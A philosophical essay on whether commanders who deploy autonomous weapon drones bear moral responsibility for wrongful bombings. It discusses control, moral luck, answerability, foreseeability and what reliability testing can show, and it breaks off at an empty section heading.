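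It seems better to accept that the parents have control over the chance but deny that this makes them responsible for a murder. Himmelreich says that control is at most a partial ground of responsibility, so he can explain the difference by something other than control. The parents had good reasons to have a child and no particular reason to expect a killing. The same considerations might excuse some commanders, but not because they lacked control.

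It still sounds odd to say that the parents "control" the chance, perhaps because we normally use the word for people who can adjust something, as a driver adjusts her speed. The commander can adjust the chance of a wrongful bombing fairly predictably, for example by choosing another region. Parents can affect how their child turns out, but much less predictably. Himmelreich's definition misses this difference because it compares only giving an order with not giving it. List and Menzies think that causation is best understood as a relation between variables that can take many values, with simple presence or absence as a special case. A similar definition of control would be based on how the chance of a wrongful bombing changes across all the orders the commander could give.

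### When the alternative is also dangerous

So far we have assumed that nobody gets hurt if the commander doesn't send the drone. Suppose instead that she would otherwise send a manned patrol, and that the pilots bomb an illegitimate target on 80 of 1,000 similar patrols. Sending the drone then lowers the chance of a wrongful bombing from 8 per cent to 5 per cent.

Whether the commander has robust tracking control over the risk depends on how we describe it. The chance of a wrongful bombing is 5 per cent with her order and 8 per cent without it. She therefore has no such control over whether there is some chance of one, or whether the chance is at least 5 per cent, because both are true either way. But she does have such control over whether the chance is exactly 5 per cent. It would be strange if her control depended on which of these descriptions we picked.

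Himmelreich avoids the problem by limiting his claim to commanders who could have kept the weapon at base without any risk of harm. This limit leaves out many cases that matter in practice. According to the philosopher Linda Eggert, advocates of developing and deploying autonomous weapons usually argue that the weapons can save lives, since they may lower the risks to civilians and military personnel. An army that accepts this argument will often replace more dangerous human patrols with drones. In those cases, Himmelreich's argument doesn't yet show that the commander has control.

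The underlying fault seems to be that the without-order clause depends on what the commander would do otherwise, rather than what she could do. A poisoner who would have shot his victim if he hadn't had any poison fails the clause, because the victim would have died anyway. Yet he obviously has control over whether the victim dies, despite his willingness to shoot, because he could have left him alone.

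One could change the definition to allow for this. A person would have control over an outcome if one of her options would make it occur in all relevantly similar situations, and another would prevent it in all of them. The poisoner passes this test, and so does the commander if she could keep both the drone and the pilots at base. She then controls whether people in the region face any risk from a patrol, even if she would in fact have sent the pilots.

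If her superiors insist on a patrol and let her choose only between the drone and the pilots, she has less control. She can decide whether the chance of a wrongful bombing is 5 or 8 per cent, but she can't reduce it to zero. She still has control over the risk, which matters when somebody asks why she sent a drone. She can justify the choice because the pilots would have been more dangerous.

This answer may not satisfy the families of the surrendering soldiers. Suppose pilots are better at recognising surrender and would have bombed this column on 1 of 1,000 patrols, while the drone bombs it on 4. By sending the drone, the commander has lowered the overall risk but quadrupled the risk to these soldiers. The families could accept that the drone was safer for the region as a whole and still ask why she sent it where soldiers might surrender.

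### A second commander

Suppose that if the commander had refused to give the order, her deputy would have given it. The drone would have flown anyway, and people in the region would have faced the same 5 per cent chance of a wrongful bombing. So she fails the without-order clause even when the outcome is defined as the risk of a wrongful bombing. Changing the definition to consider all her options doesn't help, because none of them would keep the drone on the ground.

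Himmelreich knows that definitions like his have trouble when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call overdetermination. He sets the problem aside by assuming an idealised army in which individuals on each level of the hierarchy have domains of control that don't overlap. List and Menzies also exclude cases of overdetermination from their theory. Himmelreich's assumption is a strong one, since armies need somebody to take over when an officer is killed, falls ill or refuses to carry on.

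The commander doesn't meet the definition, but she may still have control, because the definition gives only a sufficient condition. So the deputy's readiness doesn't prove the control premise. But Himmelreich hasn't refuted the premise for this commander either. He would need to show that she has some other kind of control.

He has left "relevantly similar" open to interpretation, and he could use that here. The deputy was ready to give the order but didn't give it. If we count a situation as similar only when the deputy gives no order, the drone stays on the ground whenever the commander refuses, and she satisfies both clauses. This fits how we judge other cases. A guard who beats a prisoner can't excuse himself by saying that a colleague would have done it if he hadn't. But this restriction needs a justification, because the deputy's readiness is a fact about the situation. Perhaps we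 can ignore that readiness because it contributed nothing to this mission, but then the account relies on contribution to an outcome, which is different from an outcome following an order.

This repair doesn't work if the commander and her deputy both send the order at the same moment and either order would be enough. Holding the deputy's order fixed then means that the drone flies whatever the commander does. Neither officer meets the definition alone, but the two together do, because there is a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful bombing if both give the order and none if neither does. They therefore seem to have control as a pair. Himmelreich's definition would allow for this if a pair of officers could count as a single agent, but it wouldn't determine how much of that control each of them has. Himmelreich leaves open what difference it makes that real military organisations make decisions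 collectively, through complex structures.

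## Is the commander responsible for the death or for the risk?

If the commander controls the risk of a wrongful bombing, she can be responsible for that risk. But the families of the surrendering soldiers aren't asking about a 5 per cent chance. They want to know who is responsible for the bombing that killed their relatives, and Himmelreich thinks that she didn't control that. Himmelreich presents the difficulty as a conflict between three claims:

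1. The commander did not have control over this particular bombing.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for this particular bombing.

Claim 2 means that a person is responsible for something only if she had control over that very thing. If claims 2 and 3 are both true, the commander had control over the bombing, which contradicts claim 1. So at least one of the three is false. Any two of them can be true together, so logic doesn't settle which one to give up.

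Rejecting any of the claims offers a way to resist the responsibility gap argument. Without claim 1, the control premise is false even about the particular deaths, a result that follows from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. Without claim 2, the commander's lack of control doesn't excuse her, but we still need an explanation of what makes her responsible.

Sparrow himself denies claim 3, because he accepts claims 1 and 2 and infers from them that the commander isn't responsible. Someone who denies claim 3 can therefore escape his argument only by adding, as Himmelreich does, that the commander is responsible for something else and that this is enough.

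### Luck in how things turn out

Nobody fully controls what their actions lead to. In *The objects of moral responsibility*, Khoury (2018) calls this resultant luck and considers its existence uncontroversial. Philosophers dispute resultant *moral* luck, the idea that such luck can affect people's moral responsibility. Nagel and Bernard Williams wrote the classic papers on the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Nagel distinguished luck in results from luck in people's circumstances, in their character and in the earlier causes of what they do.

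Someone who accepts resultant moral luck can say that the commander is responsible for the bombing even though the drone came across the column partly by bad luck. If the soldiers had taken another road, she would not have been responsible for any deaths. She didn't control which road they took, so claim 2 is false.

A defender of moral luck has to say which results count. Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, imagines that you turn on the light in your room without knowing that the switch also starts a torture machine next door. It would be absurd to blame you for the torture. Demirtas thinks the obvious solution, counting only those actual results that the person expected or should have expected, is unstable. If results count because people expected them, it doesn't matter whether they occur, but if they count because they occur, the torture counts too.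 Demirtas thinks anyone who requires both is merely insisting that actual results matter.

This last step seems too quick, because two conditions can matter together even if neither matters alone. Someone who bets on a horse loses her money only if she placed the bet and the horse lost, and there is no point in asking which is the real reason. A defender of moral luck can likewise say that responsibility for a result depends on both expecting it and its happening. On this view, the commander is responsible for the deaths if the drone's tests had shown that it sometimes mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters. Demirtas points out that a gap would remain whenever a machine does something unexpected, so this solution would close only some responsibility gaps.

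Many people reject resultant moral luck because it seems unfair for bad luck to make someone more blameworthy. A milder view avoids this unfairness by holding that luck can affect what people are responsible for without affecting how blameworthy they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Richards and Zimmerman. If two people try to murder someone and only one succeeds, only that one is responsible for a death, but both may deserve the same blame. Swenson's *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided* defends the same distinction.

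The milder view suits the commander's case well. The families can say that she is responsible for the deaths, and she can reply that she is no more to blame than a commander whose drone came home without attacking anybody. Being responsible for the deaths could still affect whom she has to face afterwards and what she has to explain to them.

### What the bombing reflects

People can also be responsible for things they never chose. Suppose an officer is pleased to hear of a colleague's illness. He didn't decide to be pleased and can't stop at will, but the colleague could fairly resent it because it reflects what the officer thinks of him. On rational-relations views, which Himmelreich attributes to Susan Wolf and Angela Smith, people are responsible for things that reflect their judgements and attitudes, whether or not they controlled them. Himmelreich adds that defenders of these views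 may still require what they call rational control. They reject only the requirement of control by the will, which is the kind the responsibility gap argument is about.

On a rational-relations view, the commander is responsible for the bombing insofar as it reflects her judgements and attitudes. If she had heard about the surrender and sent the drone anyway, the bombing might reflect her indifference to the soldiers' lives. But her order would reflect the same indifference even if the drone had never found the column. She knew nothing about these particular men, so we learn nothing more about her from the bombing than from the order.

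If the commander was careful, the bombing reflects her judgement that the mission was worth the risk of such mistakes, not indifference. Demirtas reports that Angela Smith recognises only one type of moral responsibility and thinks answerability captures it best. The careful commander is responsible in that sense, because others can ask her to defend her judgement. But her judgement was about the risk, not about these men. So rational-relations views seem to support much the same conclusion as Himmelreich's, although they reject claim 2 and he accepts it.

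### Tracing the bombing to an earlier choice

We blame a drunk driver for his crash because he earlier chose to drive. Tracing views, which Himmelreich finds in the work of Holly Smith, Ginet and Montminy, extend this idea. They hold that a person can be responsible for an outcome she didn't control if it goes back to a "benighting action" that she did control, presumably one that left her ignorant. For example, a commander might put off reading the test report and so not know that the drone mistakes raised arms for aimed rifles.

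A careful commander did nothing to cause her own ignorance, so we can trace the bombing only to her order. That order wasn't wrong, so it isn't clear that she can be blamed for the deaths that followed. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) reports Zimmerman's view that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. If blame for outcomes works the same way, the careful commander isn't to blame for the deaths.

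Answerability may extend from the risk to the harm more easily than blame does. If someone lights a bonfire with every precaution and a freak gust carries a spark to the neighbour's roof, she may have done nothing wrong, but the neighbour can still ask her about the fire.

Himmelreich considers the objection that on a tracing theory the commander is only indirectly responsible for the bombing, so a kind of responsibility gap returns. He replies that this would have little to do with autonomous weapons, because on a tracing theory all responsibility is indirect. He presumably means responsibility for outcomes, since people can be directly responsible for the choices we trace those outcomes to. A sniper, too, is responsible for his victim's death only through his decision to pull the trigger.

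One could also say that tracing views loosen claim 2 rather than reject it, since on these views control over an earlier choice can substitute for control over its result. Without a limit, the looser claim would make a murderer's parents responsible for the murder. The natural limit is that the person could have foreseen that kind of result when she made the choice, as a commander who knows her drone's error rate could.

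### Whether answering for something requires control

Claim 2 is most plausible about blame. It is less plausible about other kinds of responsibility, as van de Poel and Sand (2023) argue in *Responsibility beyond Control*. They accept that people are blameworthy only for things within their control. But if someone slaps you during a conversation, you can reasonably demand an explanation, even if it turns out that he has a condition that makes him hit people during seizures. On their view, he has to account for the slap as long as you have good reason to suspect he had control. If you are badly hurt, he may also have to call a doctor, whether or not he could have prevented the slap.

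The obligation they call accountability is close to what Himmelreich means by answerability. Himmelreich accepts claim 2 only for the sake of argument, and the responsibility he defends for commanders is mainly answerability. If answerability doesn't require control over what one answers for, he could accept that the commander is answerable to the families for the deaths themselves.

The commander has more to answer for than the man in the slap example, because she controlled whether the families faced the risk. Once the man has explained his condition, you have nothing more to ask him. If the commander says that she didn't control which target the drone chose, the families will still ask why she sent it.

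### Random Killing

Himmelreich can reply to his opponents on their own terms by denying claim 3, because he can still grant them the other two claims. But he then has to explain why it seems so natural to say that the commander is responsible for the bombing. He suggests that this intuition has a normative part, about whether she deserves blame or has to answer for something, and a metaphysical part, about what exactly she is responsible for and what makes her responsible. He thinks our intuitions are clear about the normative part but doubts that they are clear about the metaphysical one.

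The distinction is plausible. A customer with food poisoning may be sure that the restaurant owes him an apology without having a view on whether it should apologize for his illness or for leaving the fish out overnight. Likewise, the families may be sure that the commander has to answer to them without having a view on exactly what she is responsible for. Himmelreich proposes that she is responsible for the risk. Taking a risk seems to be what she did when she gave the order.

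Himmelreich also has to deal with the fact that people say things like "the commander is responsible for the bombing". He replies that people also speak of being responsible for taking a risk, and supports this with the Random Killing case, where the killer controls whether one of his two victims dies but not which. Himmelreich thinks it undeniable that the killer is responsible when victim 1 dies, and that his control over the broader outcome partly explains why. We can judge and treat the killer just as we otherwise would.

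It is easier to hold the killer responsible than the commander, though, because somebody was certain to die when he started the machine. Victim 1's family can say that he is responsible for there being a death, and that hers was the death that occurred. A machine that kills victim 1 with a probability of 5 per cent and otherwise kills nobody would be closer to the commander's case. If the killer runs it once and victim 1 dies, hardly anyone would say that he is responsible for endangering her but not for her death.

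His bad intentions may explain some of this reaction. Himmelreich admits that intentions are an important difference between the killer and the commander. But suppose someone runs the machine out of curiosity, hoping that nobody will die. If she dies, he too seems responsible for her death.

Himmelreich allows that the sentence "the killer is responsible for victim 1's death" might be true even though the killer's control over the broader outcome grounds his responsibility. But this is hard to reconcile with Himmelreich's own solution to the conflict. If the sentence is true, the killer is responsible for a death he didn't control, so claim 2 is false as it stands. And if the same is true of the commander, claim 3 is true.

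Himmelreich could then keep a looser version of claim 2, on which responsibility for something requires control over something suitably related to it, such as the risk of it. This seems better than his official position because it would let him say outright that the commander is responsible for the deaths because she controlled the risk of them. His opponents could reasonably object to very little in this change, since Sparrow already accepts this kind of responsibility for stray artillery shells.

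### Responsibility for the will alone

Khoury denies claim 3 for a more radical reason. He argues that everything relevant to moral responsibility is internal to the person, so people are responsible only for their inner "willings". A willing is what happens in someone's mind when she acts, and the same thing would happen in a brain in a vat that received false experiences and reasonably believed it was acting. Khoury's view implies that a commander in a vat who thinks she is sending a drone on patrol is just as responsible as a real commander with the same thoughts. Control may still matter to whether a person is responsible for a willing, but he thinks control over its effects doesn't matter.

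If internalism about responsibility is true, the control premise is irrelevant. On that view, the commander can be responsible only for her decision to send the drone, and she doesn't need control over any bombing to be responsible for that decision.

*Moral Responsibility in a Vat* finds Khoury's argument unsound. *Blameworthiness, willings, and practical decisions* finds his position inconsistent and defends the view that people can be blameworthy for their decisions. The second criticism matters less here, because a decision to send the drone is also in the commander's mind.

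Himmelreich agrees with the internalists that finding the exact object of someone's responsibility may not be very important but, unlike them, he thinks people can be responsible for things outside their own minds. In his view, the commander can be responsible for the fact that people in the region face a risk.

The two views differ if a technician grounded the drone that morning and forgot to tell the commander, so nothing happens when she gives the order. Khoury would say that she is as responsible as a commander whose drone took off. For Himmelreich, her order put nobody at risk, so there is no risk for her to be responsible for. He can deny that her responsibility depends on whether the drone happens to find the column, but he has to accept that it depends on whether the drone works, so his view doesn't entirely remove luck.

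### Two commanders who take the same risk

Suppose two commanders read the same test results and send identical drones on similar patrols, each with a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful bombing. The first commander's drone returns without attacking anybody, but the second commander's drone bombs surrendering soldiers.

Himmelreich says in a footnote that he isn't claiming that outcomes affect an agent's responsibility. On his view, then, both commanders are responsible for taking the same risk, and neither is responsible for the deaths. This seems right about blame. If both were careful, neither deserves blame, and if both were reckless, it would be unfair to blame only the one whose drone killed somebody. Demirtas likewise thinks that a soldier who deploys a drone without making sure it has passed its inspections is as blameworthy when she deploys it as she will be if it later kills a civilian,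 so the reason to punish her is the same either way.

People do tend to judge the unlucky person more harshly, but Khoury argues that hindsight distorts their judgement. He cites a 1996 study by LaBine and LaBine, in which people assessed a therapist's treatment of a patient who had talked about violence. They were more likely to call the treatment negligent if they had heard that the patient later became violent. Similarly, a board of inquiry that knows about the bombing may underestimate how careful the second commander was. Critics such as Enoch and Guttel reply that a biased belief can still be true. They are right, but the study is still a reason not to rely on our first reaction to the two commanders.

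The families, however, have good reason to want an explanation only from the second commander. If both commanders are responsible for exactly the same thing, it is unclear why only she should have to give them one.

Himmelreich could answer that the second commander exposed these particular men to the risk and the first exposed others. But suppose the first commander's drone had flown over the same column the day before without attacking it. She would then have exposed the same men to the same risk, yet the families would still have much less to ask her. The second commander differs because her drone killed the men, and responsibility for the risk leaves this out.

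The best reply is that the deaths change what the second commander has to do, but not how well or badly she acted. Suppose two people each guarantee a friend's loan, and only one of the friends repays the bank. Both guarantors made the same promise, and the one who has to pay was no more foolish to make it. Similarly, when each commander gave her order, she committed herself to answering for the harm if the risk came about. The bombing determines which of them has to answer, and to whom. HCSS (2025) makes a similar claim about weapons with unpredictable results: politicians and commanders who deployed them when they knew, or should have known, of the danger are morally responsible if and when their decision leads to unjust harm.

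It is fairly easy to explain how someone could acquire a duty to make amends without being to blame for the deaths. Demirtas points out that someone who takes another person's property by mistake has to return it, and that farmers may have to pay for damage their animals do even when the farmers aren't at fault. Demirtas mentions two possible sources of this duty for a soldier whose drone kills a civilian. One, from Khoury, is that the soldier is to blame for her decision and also caused the death. This wouldn't apply to a careful commander.

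The other possible source is what Wolf calls the nameless virtue, the readiness to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions even when one didn't foresee or control them. This could apply to the careful commander. In a related argument, Goetze claims that people who design autonomous systems have a duty to take responsibility for the harm those systems do, even though they may not be blameworthy for it, because they are so closely connected with the systems. A commander who chose the drone's mission seems at least as closely connected with what the drone did on it.

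The reply has a consequence that Himmelreich may not welcome. If the second commander has to explain herself to these families because these soldiers died, she seems to be answerable for their deaths. The difference between responsibility for the risk and responsibility for the deaths may therefore be little more than wording where answerability is concerned, but it matters more for blame. A reckless commander deserves blame for her recklessness, and whether she also deserves it for the deaths depends on whether there is resultant moral luck.

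### Whether the gap is closed

Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap causes a problem for his reply. The drone, a merely minimal agent, bombed the column. If claim 3 is false, the commander isn't responsible for the bombing, and Himmelreich names nobody else who is. A human pilot would have controlled that particular bombing and could have been responsible for it. So the definition's three conditions seem to hold, and there is still a gap, even though somebody is responsible for the risk that led to the bombing.

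Demirtas accepts that there is a gap, holding that no one is ever responsible for what a machine does because no one is ever responsible for the consequences of their actions. On this view, a soldier who carefully shoots an arrow and kills a civilian isn't responsible for the death either, so if the gap made it wrong to use drones in war, it would also make it wrong to use arrows.

Himmelreich and Demirtas therefore agree that nobody need be responsible for the particular bombing, and that this is no reason to ban the drone. But Himmelreich concludes that the responsibility gap isn't one of the problems with autonomous weapons, while Demirtas concludes that the gap is unavoidable and harmless. They disagree partly because they define the gap differently. If Demirtas is right, a human pilot would be no more responsible for the soldiers' deaths than the commander is, so the third condition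 of Himmelreich's definition fails and there is no gap in his sense. Himmelreich can't make this argument himself because he isn't an internalist.

So if Himmelreich insists that claim 3 is false, he has redescribed the gap and argued that it is harmless. If he instead loosens claim 2, so that control over the risk of a death can make someone responsible for the death, he can close the gap, at least for answerability and for deaths that result from a risk the commander knew about. Either way, the families will next ask whether anyone should have taken the risk. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think this was always the real problem, and that the builders of autonomous machines should make sure the level of risk is morally acceptable.

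The families could have asked a human pilot why he decided to fire on men who were surrendering, but now there is nobody they can ask. The commander can explain why she sent a drone that sometimes makes this mistake, and an engineer may be able to explain how the mistake happened, but no person decided to attack these men. Sparrow finds this disrespectful, but he would have to explain why responsibility for the decision to fire is enough when a shell goes astray, while responsibility for the decision to send the drone isn't.

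## Foresight and fault when the mission goes wrong

The commander ordered the drone to engage legitimate targets, but it bombed men who had surrendered. She may tell their families that she wanted the opposite. If people were responsible only for outcomes they planned, this would excuse her, however much control she had.

Himmelreich considers the idea that responsibility requires success and finds it plainly implausible when people act alone. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend only wants to get home sooner, but nobody would excuse him for a crash for that reason. The killer in Random Killing may have hoped that victim 2 would die, and he is no less responsible when victim 1 dies instead. Orders are more complicated because somebody else carries out the plan, so Himmelreich adds a case in which an order goes wrong.

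### The failed rescue

In a case Himmelreich calls Failed Rescue, an injured climber will die unless someone reaches them. The commander of a mountain rescue team orders the rangers to try, though everyone knows the rescue is risky. The attempt fails, and both the climber and one ranger die. The commander hoped to save a life and may have done nothing wrong, but the ranger's parents can still ask why he sent their son up the mountain. He owes them an answer, even if that answer clears him of blame because the forecast was good and the climber had no other chance. Himmelreich cites the philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that we must answer for harm we cause, even through an accident or mistake for which we aren't to blame.

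The drone commander's case is less sympathetic. The rangers presumably joined the team knowing the dangers, while the surrendering soldiers never agreed to risk the drone's mistakes. The climber would have died anyway, but the soldiers might have survived the war. These differences make it harder for her to justify sending the drone, but they don't give her a reason to refuse to explain her decision.

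The rescue commander has to answer for the mission whether or not he caused harm, because the decision to send the team was his. If he had kept the team at base, the climber's family could have asked him why, even though he hadn't injured the climber. But the mechanic who serviced the team's helicopter has nothing to explain unless the helicopter failed. The officer who decides whether a drone flies is answerable for the same reason as the commander.

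Sparrow could object that this makes answerability too easy to establish, since an army could close any responsibility gap by appointing an officer to answer questions. But that officer could only pass on other people's reasons. The commander can give her own reasons, which the families can judge inadequate, and her answer is worth having partly because it may show that she was at fault.

### A careful commander and a careless one

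Himmelreich says that blame depends, among other things, on what evidence the commander had and whether she took the risk in keeping with the obligations of her role. She is blameworthy if she was reckless or negligent. He doesn't define these terms, but on a common understanding she is reckless if she knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and negligent if she fails to notice one that a reasonable commander would have noticed. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, uses "negligence" more broadly, for any conduct that falls below a reasonable standard of care, whether or not the person realises it.

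Like the blameless rescue commander, a careful commander who had no sign of a surrender and sent a tested drone on a mission worth the risk has to explain herself but doesn't deserve blame.

A commander can be careless in several ways. If an intelligence officer tells her that units in the northern valley have begun to surrender, and she sends the drone there because she wants the job finished by nightfall, she is reckless. According to *War Torts*, someone who recklessly deploys a weapon in a city when the weapon can't tell lawful from unlawful targets could face prosecution for a similar fault. If the commander never opens a test report that contains a page on raised arms, she is negligent. And if her orders require her to keep an operator ready to recall the drone, and she lets him leave early, she breaches a duty of her role even if she had no particular reason to expect trouble.

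The families can blame her for the deaths only if they can show that her fault contributed to them. Suppose the report she left unread contained nothing about surrender. She was still negligent, and the army could discipline her for it, but reading the report wouldn't have saved anyone. She resembles a driver with an expired licence who hits a child he had no chance of avoiding.

Sometimes the user's fault is easy to see because the weapon did what anyone familiar with it would expect. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which generally home in on the strongest radio source within their field of search and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. If such a missile destroys a civilian transmitter in an area that contains both, the fault lies with whoever chose to use it there.

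A drone's mistake in shooting a surrendering soldier may be easier to foresee than it looks. Miller (2025) argues that machines can't recognise moral properties such as innocence, so programmers have to give them non-moral substitutes. His example is a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms who aren't close to other bipeds. A soldier who walks out alone to surrender, with his rifle still on his back, fits that description. A commander who knew that her drone used such a rule could foresee, without testing it, that it would shoot some soldiers who were surrendering.

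Porter would blame some commanders who weren't negligent. Anyone who hands a task to an autonomous system exposes other people to a risk, and Porter thinks the purpose has to justify that risk. In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta's self-driving car injures a child on the way to the supermarket. She wasn't obviously careless, but Porter asks whether she had a good moral reason to let the car drive or just enjoyed the convenience. A military counterpart might be a commander who sends an armed drone on a useless patrol because her unit has to complete its flying hours by the end of the month.

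That commander does seem blameworthy if the drone kills someone, even if it had passed every test. But we may not need a stricter standard than negligence to explain why. How much risk is reasonable normally depends on the purpose, which is why an ambulance may go through a red light when a commuter may not. Porter's standard also seems too strict when handing over the task makes people safer. If the car drives better than Jacinta does, she doesn't seem to blame for letting it drive, even if only for convenience.

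### Replacing control with foresight

Someone who accepts that the commander had enough control can still try to excuse her by arguing that she fails the epistemic condition, because nobody could have foreseen what the drone would do. Himmelreich finds this suggestion in a 2013 chapter by Roff and in Danaher's paper on the retribution gap. This excuse avoids most of his argument about control, since control doesn't guarantee foresight.

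Danaher reports Ryan Calo's argument that compensation claims against manufacturers may fail when a robot that learns does something its makers didn't anticipate. An injured person typically has to show that the manufacturer owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and many legal tests also require that the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the injury. The Future of Life Institute raises a similar problem for armies. It doubts that even the most careful programmers could predict the nearly endless range of situations in a battle, and thinks it would be at least as hard for the weapon's operators to foresee how it would react. Foreseeability also matters in criminal law, where commanders can be liable for violations by subordinates that they could have foreseen. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that this doctrine will have to change.

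Whether the commander could foresee the outcome depends on how specifically it is described. She couldn't have foreseen that the drone would bomb this column on this road. But if responsibility required foreseeing that much detail, a drunk driver could excuse himself by saying he didn't know which pedestrian he would hit.

Himmelreich asks only whether the commander could have foreseen that the drone might bomb illegitimate targets. He thinks she obviously could, since neither humans nor machines are perfect at telling them from legitimate ones. He adds that we can expect more foresight from people when the stakes are high and when their role involves making decisions that affect others. Gless, Silverman and Weigend argue similarly about criminal law that someone who lets a self-teaching robot interact with people can foresee that it might get out of control, and that this alone may be enough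 for negligence.

Gless and her co-authors would narrow the law to punish only operators who fail to take reasonable measures against the risk, because many robots benefit society. The limit also makes moral sense, because careful and careless people alike can know that something might go wrong. Everyone who drives a car knows that they might kill somebody, so knowing it doesn't help us tell good drivers from bad ones. Such general foresight is enough to make the commander answerable for taking a risk, which is mainly what Himmelreich wants to show, but it isn't enough to blame her.

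To blame a commander, we need to know whether she could have foreseen a specific kind of failure, such as that this type of drone tends to mistake surrendering soldiers for fighters in poor light. A driver should have his car serviced because brakes sometimes fail, but he shouldn't set off at all if he sees the brake warning light. Likewise, a commander who knows that the drone tends to make this mistake in poor light can wait until morning.

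Porter's classification of harms helps show which cases remain difficult. If people know and accept a system's error rate, Porter counts the resulting errors as foreseen, even though nobody wanted them or knew when they would happen. This includes a wrongful bombing within a drone's known error rate. For Porter, unforeseen harms are those outside the risks people had taken into account, such as harms from an undetected error or a genuine accident. In one example, a missile destroys a terrorist munitions factory as planned, but debris contaminates a village's only source of clean water, which nobody had realised was so close.

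### What a commander can learn from tests

Himmelreich expects armies to test autonomous weapons before deploying them, as they would any new technology, and to tell commanders how likely the weapons are to malfunction. If they do, a commander will know about the risk in practice as well as in principle. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive. Its strength depends on how much anyone can infer from a test.

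If engineers run 300 independent trials and the drone never attacks anyone it shouldn't, they can rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, that chance is about 5 per cent.

| Trials without a single failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence |
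|---|---|
| 10 | about 26 per cent |
| 100 | about 3 per cent |
| 300 | about 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | about 0.1 per cent |

At an error rate of one per cent, an army whose drones come across surrendering soldiers 200 times during a campaign would bomb them twice on average. If only 10 of the 300 trials involved surrendering soldiers, the drone's perfect record in those 10 is compatible with its bombing about one surrendering group in four. A commander who hears only that the drone passed 300 trials has learned very little about how likely it is to bomb soldiers who are surrendering.

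The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the mission. If the same 20 actors raise their arms in the same field in all 300 trials, the engineers learn much less than they would from 300 independent trials, and the results may not carry over to other conditions. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that even a rifle that hardly ever jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, and that a sandstorm can make a system unreliable within an hour. Glare from snow might make a drone unreliable too.

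Some mistakes escape testing because nobody thought to test for them. McDermid, Morgan and Porter use the term "semantic gap" for developers' inability to fully specify what an autonomous system should do. Porter traces the gap partly to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and partly to machines taking over tasks that used to rely on human interpretation and ethical judgement. Recognising surrender is such a task. If the designers thought of white flags and raised hands but not of tank crews who turn their turrets backwards, the drone could pass every test they wrote and still fire on those crews.

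Engineers could test each new version of a drone that keeps learning, but if the drone learns during a mission, they have no time to test the new version before it attacks.

It is also unclear how much of this reaches the commander. Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* criticises the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI because they rely on an unrealistic expectation that all commanders will be informed about AI systems and understand how they work. Himmelreich's reply requires somewhat less. A doctor can prescribe a drug responsibly without knowing exactly how it works, as long as she knows its side effects and which patients shouldn't take it. The commander similarly needs to know which mistakes the drone makes, roughly how often, and where the tests stop being a good guide. A single reliability score would leave most of this out. If she receives only that score and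 has no reason to suspect that it hides a problem with surrender, the fault may lie with whoever wrote the summary.

Testing will usually give commanders only an upper limit on the probability of malfunctions, and only for the conditions tested, so Himmelreich is too optimistic in saying that it will make them aware of the probability itself. This weakens his reply as it applies to blame, but not his claim that commanders can foresee that wrongful attacks may happen, since even a perfect test result leaves that possibility open.

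### Knowing that one doesn't know

A commander who can't estimate the risk may still know that she can't. Suppose an engineer tells her that nobody has tested the drone in snow, and she sends it out in snow. She can't later excuse herself by saying that its behaviour in snow was unpredictable, because that was a reason not to send it.

Miller thinks people should follow a precautionary principle with any weapon they don't understand well enough to know whether it will comply with moral principles such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. He holds military leaders who ignore this precautionary principle responsible, other things being equal, for the harm that follows, along with designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the danger. Filler likewise thinks the ethical problem with military AI is that it isn't predictable enough, since the law of war requires commanders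 to be able to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons.

Armies may even want some unpredictability, which the Lieber Institute's article notes can be an advantage in operations, presumably because the enemy can't predict the weapon either. The article suggests that this may make it unfair to judge commanders by traditional standards. That might be true for an officer who had to use the weapon her superiors gave her, but hardly for the superiors if they chose it partly for its unpredictability.

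Miller doesn't rule out weapons that learn, though he thinks armies should use them only if a human can at least override them. Armies could stop a weapon from learning during a mission, give it a small payload and a short range, and use it only where there are no civilians, as in trench warfare. These restrictions reduce the danger to civilians much more than to soldiers who surrender. Soldiers are quite likely to surrender in a trench that civilians left long ago, so a commander who relies on Miller's conditions would also have to ask how the drone responds to surrender.

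This leaves a commander who had good reason to trust misleading tests. The engineers worked carefully and the test report covered surrender, but an undetected error made the drone fire on men who knelt to surrender. The foresight version of the argument is right that the commander isn't to blame, and perhaps nobody else is either.

The commander may still be answerable. Porter argues that when people delegate a task to an autonomous system, its harmful effects remain attributable to them even if they couldn't have foreseen those effects. Porter's reason is that they authorised the system to act in their place and knew they would lose direct control over how it did the task. This applies to the commander and to the people who designed the system for that purpose or approved it. Attributability here means only that these people are open to moral appraisal, which may clear them.

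That seems right for the careful commander, and it fits Duff's principle that we have to answer even for blameless mistakes. But it is awkward for Himmelreich, who mainly defends answerability and treats foresight as a condition that might be necessary for responsibility. If Duff and Porter are right, either answerability doesn't require foresight of the harm, or foreseeing that something might go wrong is enough. Either way, the undetected error leaves at most a gap in blame.

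An undetected error also becomes easier to foresee once it has killed someone. Filler thinks that AI systems can keep detailed records of the information they considered and the options they rejected, and that such records are evidence for holding commanders to account. If the records show that the drone fired because the men were kneeling, the next commander to send the same model can't say she had no way of knowing.

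### Errors of belief and errors of intent

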